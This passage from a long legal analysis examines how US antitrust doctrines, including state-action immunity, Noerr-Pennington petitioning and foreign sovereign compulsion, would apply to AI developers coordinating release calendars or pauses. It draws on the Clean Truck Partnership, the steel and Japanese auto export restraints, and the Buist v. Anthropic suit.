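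California and the carmakers confirmed final, binding agreements in August 2020, according to Autoblog (2020). CalMatters (2020) described the arrangement as a voluntary contract, not a regulation. A state could do the same with AI developers by signing a separate contract with each and leaving each free to refuse regardless of what the others did. Separate contracts would not help much if one developer's promise depended on the others signing. An investigator could treat OpenAI and Anthropic's joint statement on safeguards as the department treated the carmakers' single signature block.

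### The truck makers' contract

California tried a more binding version in 2023 with four companies that together make about 99 percent of the heavy trucks sold in the United States. The companies and the state's air regulator all signed one document, the Clean Truck Partnership, in which the companies promised to follow California's emissions rules even if a court found that the state had no authority to impose them. The FTC investigated and published its objections in the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025).

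The FTC worried that one truck maker might try to enforce the limits against a competitor, and that voters could not easily change a scheme the state had written into a contract. Its best argument was about the truck makers' promise to comply regardless of the state's authority, which FTC staff called the "Dead Hand Provision". In June 2025 the President signed resolutions withdrawing the federal approval California needed for its rules. If the promise still held after that, competitors would be limiting output together without a valid state policy.

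The commission closed the case in August 2025 without deciding whether the companies had broken the law. The makers promised never to enforce the deal against one another or to sign another like it. The commission's statement gives only its own view, which no court has adopted, and the administration opposed California's truck rules for other reasons. Still, the commission's last argument is hard to answer, because immunity that comes from a state's authority cannot outlast that authority. A pause agreement that AI developers promised to keep after a state law lapsed would have the same defect.

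In October 2025 a federal judge stopped California from enforcing the partnership. The judge relied on the federal Clean Air Act, not antitrust law (Climate Litigation Database), and the parties were still arguing the case in June 2026 (Law360).

### A shared release calendar

Suppose a state passes a law that lets frontier developers jointly propose a calendar for releasing their most capable models, so that officials have time to prepare for each one. Three developers propose March, May and July, and a state board rules on the proposal. The law passes the first part of the *Midcal* test because it specifies the conduct it permits. If it had only directed the board to "promote the safe development of AI", the developers would probably fail this part, as the hospital authority did in *Phoebe Putney*.

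**The board must approve each date.** The board hears evidence, including from customers who want the models sooner. It moves the second release from May to April and gives written reasons. The calendar is then very likely immune for the dates the board approved. The developers could still be liable if they hold their models back while the board deliberates because they have promised each other to, or if they quietly stick to May after the board has chosen April. In both cases, they are keeping an agreement that no official has approved.

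If the developers' release dates take effect after 30 days unless the state board objects, the arrangement is like the one in *Ticor*, and immunity depends on what the board did in those 30 days. If its staff examined the models, questioned the dates and recorded why they let them stand, the developers have a reasonable defense, though they would have to prove all of it. If nobody reviewed the dates, the developers have no immunity. They have also given the state a signed copy of a horizontal agreement on release dates, which a court might well condemn under the per se rule.

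**Developers control the board.** Six of its eight members work for the companies that proposed the calendar. Under *North Carolina Dental*, their review of the dates, however careful, does not count as the state supervision that immunity requires, because they work in the market they regulate. The state could fix this by giving an independent official the final decision on each date. The Court did not say how many members make a "controlling number", but a board with two developer employees among nine members is probably safe unless those two can block a decision. AI boards are likely to run into this problem because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or own shares in them.

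**The board sets the dates itself.** The developers are in the strongest position if the law orders each of them to follow a calendar that the board wrote, because they would not need to agree on anything. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), which upheld a rent-control ordinance, the Court said that competitors do not conspire merely by obeying the same law.

Even a well-designed board would leave two uncertainties. First, California's raisin rules applied to sales inside the state, although over 90 percent of the crop ended up elsewhere. But a developer usually releases a model everywhere at once, so a state calendar would in practice delay customers in the other 49 states, and those states could challenge it under the Constitution's Commerce Clause. Second, the Court in *Ticor* left open whether the immunity binds the FTC when it sues under its own statute, which it used to investigate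 the truck makers, as Daimler Truck North America (2025) noted in its letter to the agency.

### What California and New York have enacted

Neither of the two main state laws on frontier AI authorizes such a calendar. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state's emergency office about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires safety plans and incident reports. Both laws impose these duties on each company separately, and neither authorizes developers to agree on when to release a model or an official to approve such an agreement. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable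 risk of critical harm, but that ban would also have applied to each developer separately.

The penalties in California's law do not give antitrust immunity to developers who agree on what their safety frameworks will say. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If three developers agreed to put the same clause in their frameworks, promising to stop training if any of them found a certain dangerous capability, California could fine a developer for breaking that promise. The pause would then look like a legal duty, but the state would be enforcing terms that the companies had written and no official had reviewed, as it did with the wine prices in *Midcal*. Each developer could still lawfully write the clause alone.

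## Protection for asking the government to act

Neither California nor New York has a law that lets AI developers agree on a slower pace, so developers that want one have to ask for it. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court decisions of the 1960s, lets competitors ask together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. The doctrine does not protect developers that start doing what they have asked for before the government acts.

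### The railroads' campaign against trucks

After the Second World War, the eastern railroads were losing long-distance freight to trucks. Twenty-four of them hired a public relations firm to campaign for state laws on truck weights and taxes and for stricter enforcement against overloaded trucks. Much of the firm's material appeared under the names of seemingly independent civic groups and citizens. Truckers said the campaign persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier loads. Forty-one truck operators and their trade association sued under the Sherman Act and won at trial.

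The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the railroads in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961). Justice Hugo Black began with the principle of the raisin case, that a restraint imposed by valid government action does not violate the Act. He reasoned that if a legislature may restrict trade, citizens must be free to ask it to do so, because representatives need to know what the people they represent want. He also distinguished an agreement to seek a law from a cartel, whose members give up their own freedom to trade.

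The First Amendment gives people the right to petition the government, and Black would not lightly assume that Congress had meant to invade it. The Court therefore interpreted the Sherman Act as not covering such campaigns. It did not need to decide whether the Constitution would have protected the railroads if the Act had covered them.

The trial judge found that the railroads' only purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors. The Court held that this made no difference, since people often seek laws that help them and hurt their rivals, and supply much of the information that governments use. It disapproved of the fake civic groups (the truckers had used them too) but held that the Act condemns restraints of trade, "not political activity". So even if the largest AI labs are seeking regulation to shut out challengers, as some critics suspect, that motive alone does not give the critics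 an antitrust case.

### The coal companies and the minimum wage

In *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington* (1965), lobbying was only part of the alleged plan. Phillips Brothers, a small coal company, claimed that the miners' union and the large mine operators had blamed overproduction for the industry's troubles and agreed to eliminate the smaller companies. Together they persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power producer. They also urged the TVA to buy less coal on the spot market, where many purchases were exempt from that wage. Phillips alleged that four of the larger companies then colluded to cut prices on that market. A jury awarded Phillips $90,000 in damages before trebling.

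The Court reversed because the trial judge had let the jury treat the lobbying as part of the conspiracy. Joint efforts to influence officials do not violate the Act, "either standing alone or as part of a broader scheme" that does violate it. Phillips could not recover any loss that the Secretary's wage order had caused. But the lobbying did not excuse the rest of the alleged plan, and Phillips could still pursue its claim about the price-cutting.

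A footnote in the opinion may matter more to AI developers than the holding. It allows a trial judge to admit evidence of lobbying that helps show the purpose and character of other conduct, if the evidence is not unduly prejudicial. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the subscribers cannot win damages for the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, but they may be able to show it to the jury as evidence of what the companies' working group was for.

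### Sham petitions and friendly officials

In *Noerr*, Black left an exception for a campaign that is "a mere sham" to cover direct interference with a competitor's business. The Court applied the exception in *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), which also extended the doctrine to requests to agencies and courts. A group of trucking companies allegedly paid into a monthly fund to oppose nearly every application by rivals for operating rights, with or without good grounds. The Court let the case proceed because the companies' alleged aim was to keep rivals from using the agencies and courts at all. It added that misrepresentations tolerated in politics may not be protected when an agency or court is deciding a case.

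The Court later made a sham harder to prove. In *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993), film studios had sued a hotel for copyright infringement because it rented videodiscs of their films to guests. The studios lost, and the hotel called their suit a sham. The Court disagreed, holding that a lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to succeed *and* the plaintiff is using the process itself, rather than its result, to hurt a competitor. In 2017 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the first half of that test to 24 filings a cable company had made to keep a telephone company out of its market. It assumed that none had won a meaningful victory but found no sham because each had been reasonable when made.

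A sincere request for limits on AI is far from a sham under these decisions. The sham exception would matter more if Congress created an agency to license frontier models. Large developers could then object to a challenger's application, but they would risk antitrust liability if they agreed to object to every such application.

A plaintiff might argue instead that officials had joined the companies' conspiracy, as Omni did in *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising, Inc.* (1991). One company owned more than 95 percent of the billboard market in Columbia, South Carolina. Its majority owner was a friend of the mayor, and it gave local politicians money and free billboard space. After Omni, a newcomer, began putting up billboards in 1981, the incumbent asked the city for restrictions. The city froze new billboard construction for 180 days and later adopted spacing rules that hurt Omni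 and spared existing billboards. A jury found a conspiracy and awarded Omni $1 million before trebling.

The Court overturned the verdict and refused to create an exception for conspiracies with officials. It said that officials often agree to do what citizens urge, and should, so almost any successful lobbying could look like a conspiracy. Bribery may break other laws, but it does not turn a city's regulation into a private restraint. The incumbent's lobbying was not a sham either, because the incumbent wanted the ordinance and was not using the hearings merely to delay Omni.

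The billboard case helps the leading AI developers. A government moratorium on new frontier models would also favor companies whose products are already on sale, and those companies could still lobby for it, including at private dinners with the officials in charge. But Columbia's council had power over billboards under state law and used it, whereas an official who only agrees that a pause is a good idea has not imposed one. The Court also left Omni free to pursue its claims that the incumbent had spread false rumors and induced customers to break contracts.

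### The vote on plastic pipes

Companies sometimes influence the law through a private body whose standards governments copy. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt with little or no change. In 1980 the code approved steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, and the association was about to vote on approving plastic conduit. The country's largest maker of steel conduit and its allies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote no, and paid more than $100,000 for their memberships and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

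In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), a maker of plastic conduit sued a steel company for keeping its product out of a private association's electrical code and won $3.8 million before trebling. The damages covered only the sales it lost because the code influenced buyers, inspectors and insurers, and excluded any loss caused by governments that adopted the code as law. The Supreme Court held that the doctrine protecting petitions to government did not shield the steel company from those damages. The association had no official authority, and some of its voting members stood to gain from keeping a rival product out. The steel company had gone beyond persuading an independent decision-maker by organizing the association's vote.

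The steel company's safety concerns did not give it immunity, which is relevant to AI developers. The jury found that the company had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, and there was some scientific basis for fearing that it would give off toxic fumes in a fire. Two dissenting justices objected that the ruling exposed people who write safety codes to antitrust suits, and the majority admitted that the case was "close to the line".

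### Asking for a pause and starting one

The steel company had argued that the doctrine covers anything competitors do in a genuine attempt to influence government. The Court answered that this would permit, among other things, output restrictions meant to "dramatize the plight of their industry and spur legislative action". AI developers who stop releasing models to make Congress pay attention would be doing something very similar.

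Two years later the Court decided such a case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). The Washington lawyers who refused new cases until the city raised their fees also defended their boycott as a form of lobbying, but the Court held that *Noerr* did not protect the boycott. The railroads in *Noerr* wanted a restraint that would exist only if a government created it, whereas the lawyers created theirs themselves to get a law passed. The boycott would have done the same harm while it lasted even if the city had never acted. The FTC's order left the lawyers free to lobby and to publicize their cause.

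Protection for AI developers usually depends on whether customers would lose anything if the government ignored the request. If three developers ask Congress for a six-month pause and Congress does nothing, customers still get every model on time. But if the developers pause for six months while they ask, customers wait regardless of what Congress does.

Losing the doctrine's protection doesn't make the conduct unlawful. A court would then apply the ordinary tests for agreement and unreasonable restraint.

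### Five joint acts by AI developers

**A joint letter to Congress** is the safest of the five. The developers may meet to write it, ask for rules that would burden smaller rivals, and repeat the request in advertisements and essays, since *Noerr* covered a campaign aimed at the public. They should not include promises to one another in the letter. Felstead quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If that sentence appeared in a letter that its rivals also signed, a defense lawyer would describe it as an explanation to Congress of what a law could achieve, and a plaintiff's lawyer would call it an offer that the other signatories had accepted. Amodei's September essay raises the same difficulty because he addressed Washington and his competitors in one text.

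**A joint request for an exemption** from antitrust law is also petitioning, whether the developers send it to Congress or to an enforcement agency. They have reason to ask for one, as an article in Just Security calls antitrust fears a central factor deterring developers from working together on AI risks. The Justice Department and the FTC opened a public inquiry in 2026 into guidance on collaboration among competitors, and Felstead notes that several submissions asked for protection for joint safety work. Developers who describe the kind of pause they would like permission to negotiate are only making a request. Enclosing a finished agreement that takes effect on approval is riskier, because a plaintiff would argue that each developer was already planning around the others' promises. The developers would still have a better defense than if they had already begun to follow the agreement.

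**Joint drafting of standards at an agency's invitation** falls between lobbying and the vote on plastic conduit. If officials with legal authority review the draft, make their own decision and issue a binding rule, the developers have persuaded a government, and *Pennington* bars damages for harm the rule causes. If the agency publishes the draft as voluntary guidance and the developers agree to follow it, any delay comes from their own agreement. The standards meetings that companies promised in the White House Accord look more like the fire association's, since the accord gives no public official the final decision.

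Lawyers could disagree about whether the developers are protected when an agency adopts the draft word for word. The developers would cite *Omni*, where the Court refused to look behind an official act for selfish motives. A plaintiff would cite *A.D. Bedell Wholesale Co. v. Philip Morris* (2001), in which a federal appeals court wrote that "[p]assive government approval is insufficient" (quoted in *What encompasses petitioning?*, a chapter in a treatise on the doctrine). The plaintiff's argument is weaker if the agency had the power to issue the rule, because the approval then has legal force.

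**Exchanging release dates to prepare that draft** is the hardest to classify. The developers would say that an agency cannot plan a testing schedule without the dates, and that the exchange is incidental to a genuine petition. That argument is reasonable, because the Court in *Noerr* valued the information that interested parties give to government. But each developer would learn when its rivals planned to launch, and could relax its efforts or delay its own launch, even if the agency never used the draft. The exchange is also unnecessary, since each company can send its dates to the agency in confidence and let officials combine them. A court would probably deny protection and then ask, under the rule of reason, whether the exchange had reduced competition. It would judge the developers more harshly if they had also agreed to change the dates.

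**An agreement among developers to hold back models until a law passes** is what the doctrine most clearly fails to protect. The developers might compare themselves to the Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, whose boycott of white merchants the Court protected in 1982. But the boycotters were customers seeking equal treatment, and the Court has since denied that protection to competitors who stand to profit from less competition. Developers may profit in this way if a pause keeps their current models on sale for longer.

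The developers could also argue that they were only complying early with a coming law. The treatise cites a 2006 appeals court decision, *In re Tamoxifen Citrate*, for the view that anticompetitive action is not protected if it is taken before a government adopts the industry's standard. Even after a bill has passed, an agreement among developers to comply before it takes effect is a private agreement, though each company may decide on its own to comply early.

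Developers have a better argument if governments sign the pause too. In *Bedell*, a wholesaler challenged the 1998 settlement between cigarette makers and the states, which penalized the companies that signed it for gaining market share. The court thought that the wholesaler had described an antitrust violation and that the states did not supervise prices closely enough for state-action immunity. It still protected the cigarette makers, because negotiating a settlement with the states was a form of petitioning the government. Developers could cite the decision to defend a contract with several states to delay their models. But the cigarette makers were settling lawsuits that the states had brought against them, and a court might not extend the ruling to companies that proposed the contract themselves.

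## The steel and auto restraint agreements in law

American officials have asked rival companies to hold back together before, in steel from 1968 and in cars in 1981. They wanted foreign companies to sell less in the United States so that American producers could recover. When foreign producers limit their exports at the importing government's request, trade lawyers call it a voluntary restraint agreement or a voluntary export restraint. The steel producers answered the request themselves, by letter, and risked antitrust suits for six years. The carmakers waited until their own government ordered them to comply, which the US Attorney General had said would be much safer.

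### The letters to the State Department

American steel imports rose from just over 1 million tons in 1957 to almost 18 million in 1968, mostly from Japan and Western Europe. Members of Congress introduced bills to impose quotas. President Johnson's officials feared that quotas would provoke retaliation under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade, and would be hard to end. They also ruled out agreements with other governments, because official limits would cause those governments political trouble at home. The remaining option was an agreement with the foreign steel companies themselves.

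State Department officials talked with the Japanese and European producers' associations from June to December 1968. The associations then wrote to the Secretary of State, saying how much steel they intended to ship in each of the next three years. American steelmakers and unions wanted more time, so President Nixon's officials obtained new letters in May 1972 that covered the period through 1974.

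In the 1972 letters, the Japanese producers said they would ship about 6.5 million short tons that year and the Europeans about 8 million, and both could ship 2.5 percent more in each of the following two years. Stainless steel, tool steel and other alloys each had a separate limit. The producers said they assumed that the arrangement would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others, that the United States would impose no restrictions of its own, and that they were breaking no American or international law.

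AI developers who respond to an NSA request might well want the same three assurances. The first is the most dangerous to write down because it makes each company's restraint conditional on its rivals' restraint.

The US government had no legal means of enforcing the letters, but the producers took them seriously. When the Japanese companies shipped too much steel in 1969, they accepted a smaller quota for 1970 to make up for it, and they did the same after shipping too much in 1972.

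### The two Consumers Union rulings

Consumers Union, an American consumer organization, sued State Department officials and several steel producers in 1972. It claimed that the arrangements violated Section 1 and that the officials had bypassed the procedures Congress required for limiting imports. Consumers Union then agreed to dismiss the antitrust claim permanently, for what the appeals court later called "reasons best known to itself", so no court ever decided whether the steel producers had broken antitrust law.

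Judge Gerhard Gesell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Rogers* (1973), still had a good deal to say about it. He made two declarations:

- The executive branch had no authority to exempt the steel arrangements from the antitrust laws, and the arrangements were not exempt.
- Officials could make arrangements with foreign steel companies as long as these did not violate laws such as the Sherman Act, and they did not have to follow the procedures of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962.

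Gesell reasoned that a president must carry out the law and so cannot promise companies that it is legal to do what his officials encouraged. The government had cited *Parker v. Brown*, the raisin case. He replied that a legislature had created the restraint protected in *Parker*, and that officials who carry out a law cannot write their own exceptions to it. He wrote that a flat agreement among foreign producers to limit sales of a substantial amount of goods in the United States violates the Sherman Act, and he saw "very serious questions" about the steel arrangements.

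He accepted that the producers had believed the arrangements were legal and that the Secretary of State had encouraged this belief in good faith. But he called the belief mistaken and urged everyone involved to reconsider. He also thought that a court might well have found implied immunity if officials had followed the 1962 Act.

In *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. Henry A. Kissinger* (1974), the D.C. Circuit threw out the first declaration and kept the core of the second. Judge Carl McGowan, writing for two of the three judges, reasoned that officials had never claimed to grant an exemption, so there was no dispute for a court to settle. He did not say that Gesell was wrong about exemptions. He then held that nothing in the Constitution or the trade statutes had prevented the officials from seeking the letters. The President had in effect said that he would not try to limit imports by law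 if they stayed at a tolerable level, and McGowan saw no difference between this and the warnings every president gives industries to change their ways. The court expressly took no view on how the Sherman Act applied.

Judge Harold Leventhal dissented. He thought the letters were binding agreements in all but name, and that Congress had required public hearings before officials could make them. Steel buyers had no chance to object. He warned that if letters this detailed counted as mere exhortation, a president could arrange similar ones with every industry, at home and abroad. He would still have protected the producers by applying the ruling only to the future. A retroactive ruling might have weakened their ability to argue in later antitrust suits that they had relied on official assurances. In 1975 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

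Gesell's statement that the executive cannot exempt a restraint from antitrust law therefore has no legal force, although it follows from *Socony-Vacuum*. The surviving ruling concerns only what officials may do. If a court applied it to the cryptography pause, the NSA would probably have done nothing wrong by asking, because McGowan's comparison covers warnings to any industry. Whether the developers' response was lawful would remain a separate question, as it did for the steel producers.

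### Immunity after the fact

Congress removed the producers' risk in section 607 of the Trade Act of 1974, enacted on 3 January 1975. The provision, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Voluntary limitations on exports of steel to United States* (1975), protects anyone from damages, penalties and other sanctions under the federal antitrust laws and similar state laws for negotiating, joining or carrying out a voluntary limit on steel exports to the United States. It applies only if the Secretary of State or his delegate requested the arrangement before the Act became law and the arrangement ended by 1 January 1975.

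Because of those dates, Congress forgave the old arrangements but authorized no new ones. The steel limits had expired three days before the Act became law. For almost two years before that, the producers had been following limits that a federal judge had publicly called legally doubtful. Sousa (1982), in *Regulating Japanese Automobile Imports*, notes that the immunity covered American steelmakers as well as foreign ones. The Americans needed it too, since they had lobbied for the limits and officials had consulted them.

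### The car limit of 1981

The three largest American carmakers lost $4.2 billion in 1980, and Japanese companies' share of new car sales reached about 22 percent. The United Automobile Workers union and Ford asked the International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, to find that imports were a substantial cause of the industry's injury. The commissioners voted three to two against the union and Ford. The majority blamed the recession and the American companies' inability to make enough small cars.

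The vote mattered because the Trade Act of 1974 let a president negotiate import limits only after the commission found injury. The commission had found injury from Japanese television sets in 1977, and President Carter then negotiated an open agreement with Tokyo. President Reagan had promised help to Chrysler workers during his 1980 campaign, but after the vote he had no clear legal authority to negotiate a similar deal for cars.

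Reagan's cabinet was split between officials who wanted temporary limits and free traders who did not. Meanwhile, Senators John Danforth and Lloyd Bentsen introduced a bill to hold Japanese car imports to 1.6 million a year for three years. Cohen's *The Route to Japan's Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* draws on interviews with the participants to reconstruct how the administration reached a middle course. William Brock, the US Trade Representative, told Cohen that officials rejected a formal agreement because "laws didn't allow it" and "politically, we didn't want to do it". A unilateral US quota would have violated the country's GATT commitments. Reagan also did not want to abandon free trade in his first months in office.

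Antitrust law also made an informal deal with the Japanese companies dangerous. In March 1981 Attorney General William French Smith advised that private lawsuits would jeopardize any limit without the backing of Japanese law. The Christian Science Monitor's *US says any auto curb by Japan needs legal grit* (1981) reported that Brock released this opinion after the Japanese government said it did not plan to use its legal powers. Rokusuke Tanaka, Japan's trade minister, had hoped the carmakers would restrain themselves. In April the Justice Department briefed a senior official of his ministry, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), in Washington on how to run a limit without breaking American law.

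Brock flew to Tokyo at the end of the month. Reagan had told him to accept whatever the Japanese chose and to suggest no numbers. Tanaka offered a ceiling of 1.7 million cars for one year. After telephoning senators in Washington, Brock said he worried that this would not stop the bill. The next day Tanaka offered a tighter package, which Brock said would be enough. On 1 May Japan announced that it would export no more than 1.68 million cars to the United States in the year from April 1981, almost 8 percent fewer than the year before. It kept some limit until March 1994, although the Bush and Clinton administrations made clear that they no longer wanted one.

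Officially, Japan had made its own decision after hearing an American explanation of the industry's troubles. This spared Reagan from defending a quota and avoided the question of whether he had the power to negotiate one. But the arrangement also involved a government with the power to order the carmakers to comply, which the steel producers had lacked.

### The directives and the Attorney General's letter

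Two letters dated 7 May 1981 explained how the limit would work. Matsushita and Repeta (1982) reprint both in *Restricting the Supply of Japanese Automobiles*. In the first, Japan's ambassador, Yoshio Okawara, told Smith that MITI would send each carmaker a written directive stating the maximum number of cars it could export to the United States. Each company would have to report its exports and would face punishment for failing to report or reporting falsely. If a company seemed likely to exceed its maximum, the government would promptly require licences for car exports to the United States and refuse licences for any cars above the limit. Exporting without a licence would then be an offence under Japanese law.

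Okawara asked the Justice Department to support his government's view that the plan did not violate American antitrust law. Smith replied the same day that the companies' compliance "would properly be viewed as having been compelled by the Japanese government". He said the same was true of MITI's division of the total among the companies, and that American courts would likely agree.

Dividing the export total among the carmakers was the most sensitive part of the plan, because Section 1 most plainly forbids rivals from dividing a fixed total among themselves. Here MITI made the division. It reportedly allotted 99 percent of the total according to each company's exports in 1979 and 1980 and gave the rest to Isuzu, whose largest shareholder was General Motors. Toyota and Nissan, the two largest producers, criticized their shares. Matsushita and Repeta thought that no Japanese carmaker would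 have cut its exports without knowing that the others would do the same. The directives gave each company that assurance without any promise from a rival.

The plan's weakness was that no Japanese statute expressly authorized MITI to issue the directives. The ministry was using administrative guidance, a common Japanese practice in which officials make an informal request and hold their formal powers in reserve. Japanese scholars agreed that a company could lawfully refuse such a request, and under the American cases, a company that could lawfully have refused has no defense. Matsushita and Repeta answered that the companies had no real choice, because MITI had announced exactly what it would do if a company disobeyed and had the power to do it. They found it "unimaginable" that an American court would refuse to protect the carmakers.

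They were probably right about the result, but one of their arguments now looks weak. They treated the carmakers' expected losses as strong evidence of compulsion, since companies do not willingly give up profits. They acknowledged that a ministry that limits every company's sales could enforce a cartel perfectly, but doubted that prices would rise enough to make up for the lost sales. In fact the larger Japanese carmakers earned windfall profits, as Cohen recounts, so by 1984 a plaintiff could have argued that the carmakers had little reason to resist the order.

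Smith's letter was also only a prediction. It came from the department that would have brought any federal prosecution, so it made one very unlikely, but it did not stop anyone else from suing. Matsushita and Repeta thought that dealers in Japanese cars, whose supply the limit had cut, had the best claim.

### Steel again, with a statute

Steel came before Reagan again in 1984, this time after the International Trade Commission found that imports had injured much of the industry. He rejected the tariffs and quotas the Commission recommended, and in September his administration set out to negotiate limits with the main exporting countries. That October Congress passed the Steel Import Stabilization Act, which let the President enforce these arrangements at the border, where customs officers could turn away steel that lacked a required export licence. To keep this power, the President had to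 find each year that the large American steelmakers were reinvesting their cash flow in steel and spending some of it on retraining workers. Congress renewed the program in 1989, and it ended in March 1992.

The new arrangements closed both gaps in the steel letters of 1968 and 1972. Congress had approved the program in advance, and Japanese exporters were following instructions from their own government. According to Mitsuo Matsushita's *A Japanese View of United States Trade Laws* (1987), the Japanese government directed the steel industry to form an export association that would limit shipments to the United States, and warned that it would impose compulsory licensing if the industry did not comply.

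This was riskier than the method Japan had used for cars, because the members of an association have to deal with one another. If the directive fixed the total and the members worked out the shares, a plaintiff could have challenged the shares as an agreement among the companies.

Matsushita thought the antitrust problem remained after the 1984 statute. He saw little risk from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, which were unlikely to challenge restraints their own government had negotiated, but he worried about treble damages in private suits. An American company had already sued a group of Japanese steelmakers and trading companies. He proposed that Congress exempt restraints negotiated between governments from treble damages and have courts judge them under the rule of reason, with a presumption that they are lawful. He also found it ironic that Japan had to make voluntary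 restraints compulsory to satisfy American laws written to protect free competition.

### Foreign sovereign compulsion

Smith's letter relied on foreign sovereign compulsion, a defense that protects a company from American antitrust liability for conduct that a foreign government ordered on its own territory. Without it, a company could be punished in one country for obeying the law of another, and American judges could, in effect, condemn another government's policy. Matsushita and Repeta quote a 1977 Justice Department guide that describes the defense's limits. The defense does not cover acts inside the United States, the order must come from a true public authority acting within its powers, and the government must be acting as a government, not as a business.

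Courts have fairly easily rejected the defense when a foreign government merely approved of a restraint. In *United States v. Watchmakers of Switzerland Information Center* (1962), Swiss watchmakers and American importers had agreed to measures that held back watchmaking in the United States. The Swiss government supported the industry's rules and told the court that the companies had acted "at the behest and with the encouragement" of the state. The judge ruled against the companies because Swiss law had not required the agreements.

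The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Continental Ore Co. v. Union Carbide & Carbon Corp.* (1962). During the Second World War, the Canadian government had made a Union Carbide subsidiary the only purchasing agent for vanadium, a metal used to harden steel. Continental, an American supplier, said that the subsidiary used this position to shut it out of Canada. The Court held that the subsidiary's conduct was not protected just because Canadian law permitted it, since there was no evidence that Canadian officials had told the subsidiary to exclude anyone.

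*Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970) reached the opposite result. An American refiner could not get Venezuelan crude oil because the Venezuelan government had told the oil companies not to supply it. The refiner's main shareholders were apparently political opponents of the government. The order was oral, and a Venezuelan lawyer testified that the ministry could issue binding orders only by publishing them. The federal judge in Delaware considered that irrelevant. Once the companies had shown that an official gave the order, he would not examine whether it was valid under Venezuelan law. The companies' defense was also stronger because they had been eager to sell to the refiner before the ban and gained nothing by stopping.

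The Supreme Court had a chance to settle the doctrine in *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986). American television makers accused Japanese ones of conspiring to drive them out of business. Part of their case concerned minimum export prices that the Japanese companies had agreed on in the 1960s. MITI told the trial court in 1975 that it had directed the agreement and that the companies had "no alternative". The Supreme Court did not decide whether MITI's direction protected the companies from liability. It held that the plaintiffs had too little evidence of a plan to undercut them, and that they could not recover for an agreement to keep prices up, because higher prices help competitors.

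In the most recent major case, which took sixteen years, American buyers of vitamin C sued Chinese manufacturers in 2005 for fixing export prices and limiting export volumes. China's Ministry of Commerce told the court that Chinese law had required the companies to coordinate. But China had told the World Trade Organization that it had stopped controlling vitamin C exports in 2002, and some industry documents described the coordination as voluntary. In 2013 a jury found for the buyers, and the judgment came to about $147 million.

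The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the judgment in 2016. It held that American courts had to accept a foreign government's reasonable account of its own law. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical* (2018). It held that judges should give such an account respectful consideration but can also look at other evidence, including the same government's other statements. The Second Circuit then examined Chinese law itself and in 2021 ruled for the manufacturers again, 2–1. It held that Chinese law did require them to fix prices and reduce exports, and it dismissed the case out of deference to China's interests, a principle called international comity.

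These decisions fit Smith's advice of 1981 reasonably well. A court would have considered Okawara's letter with respect, as an official account, and then asked whether the threat of licensing amounted to a legal requirement. The vitamin C ruling helps the carmakers' position because the vitamin manufacturers won even though they benefited from higher prices. A court that followed *Continental Ore* closely might have hesitated to accept administrative guidance as a defense if a company could lawfully refuse to follow it.

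### What AI developers could borrow

The 1981 auto restraint carried less antitrust risk than the steel letters because officials did the coordinating. MITI set the total and each company's share, dealt with each company separately and collected the reports itself. An American agency could design an AI pause the same way, sending each frontier developer a separate directive and monitoring them confidentially.

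But copying the method would not give AI developers the legal backing that MITI gave Japanese carmakers. The ministry could threaten to require licences for every car bound for the United States because Japan's trade statutes let the government control exports. The nearest American equivalent, the Commerce Department's power over exports, is poorly suited to controlling research done inside an American company.

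Developers who have already paused could ask Congress for something like section 607. The steel precedent shows that Congress can forgive a restraint after it has ended, under state law as well as federal law, and the 2008 statute that protected AT&T is a later example from outside antitrust. But members of Congress had wanted steel import limits in the first place, and American steelmakers and unions had asked for the extension. A pause in AI research would have fewer supporters in industry, and customers who were already suing would fight a bill that ended their case.

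Section 607 protected only arrangements that the Secretary of State or his delegate had requested. If Congress used similar language for the NSA, the three developers that reportedly paused their cryptography research could qualify, but they would need proof of who asked them, when, and for what. The slowdown alleged in *Buist v. Anthropic* would not qualify, because the plaintiffs say the companies arranged it themselves.

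An American company cannot use foreign sovereign compulsion as a defense for obeying its own government inside the United States. It has to rely on implied immunity, so a judge would ask whether Congress had given the NSA the power to issue its order. The judge in *Interamerican* refused to ask whether the Venezuelan government had the power to issue its order.

Suppose Washington persuaded the Chinese government to order Chinese labs to stop some line of research, much as it persuaded Japan to limit car exports, while the NSA merely asked American developers to stop the same work. If someone then sued all of them in an American court over a common pause, the Chinese labs would have the better defense because their government had ordered them to stop. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be in between. A British order to stop training a model there could protect what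 the company did in Britain, but it would not cover a promise to OpenAI to hold back in California.

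## What the steel and auto agreements did to the market

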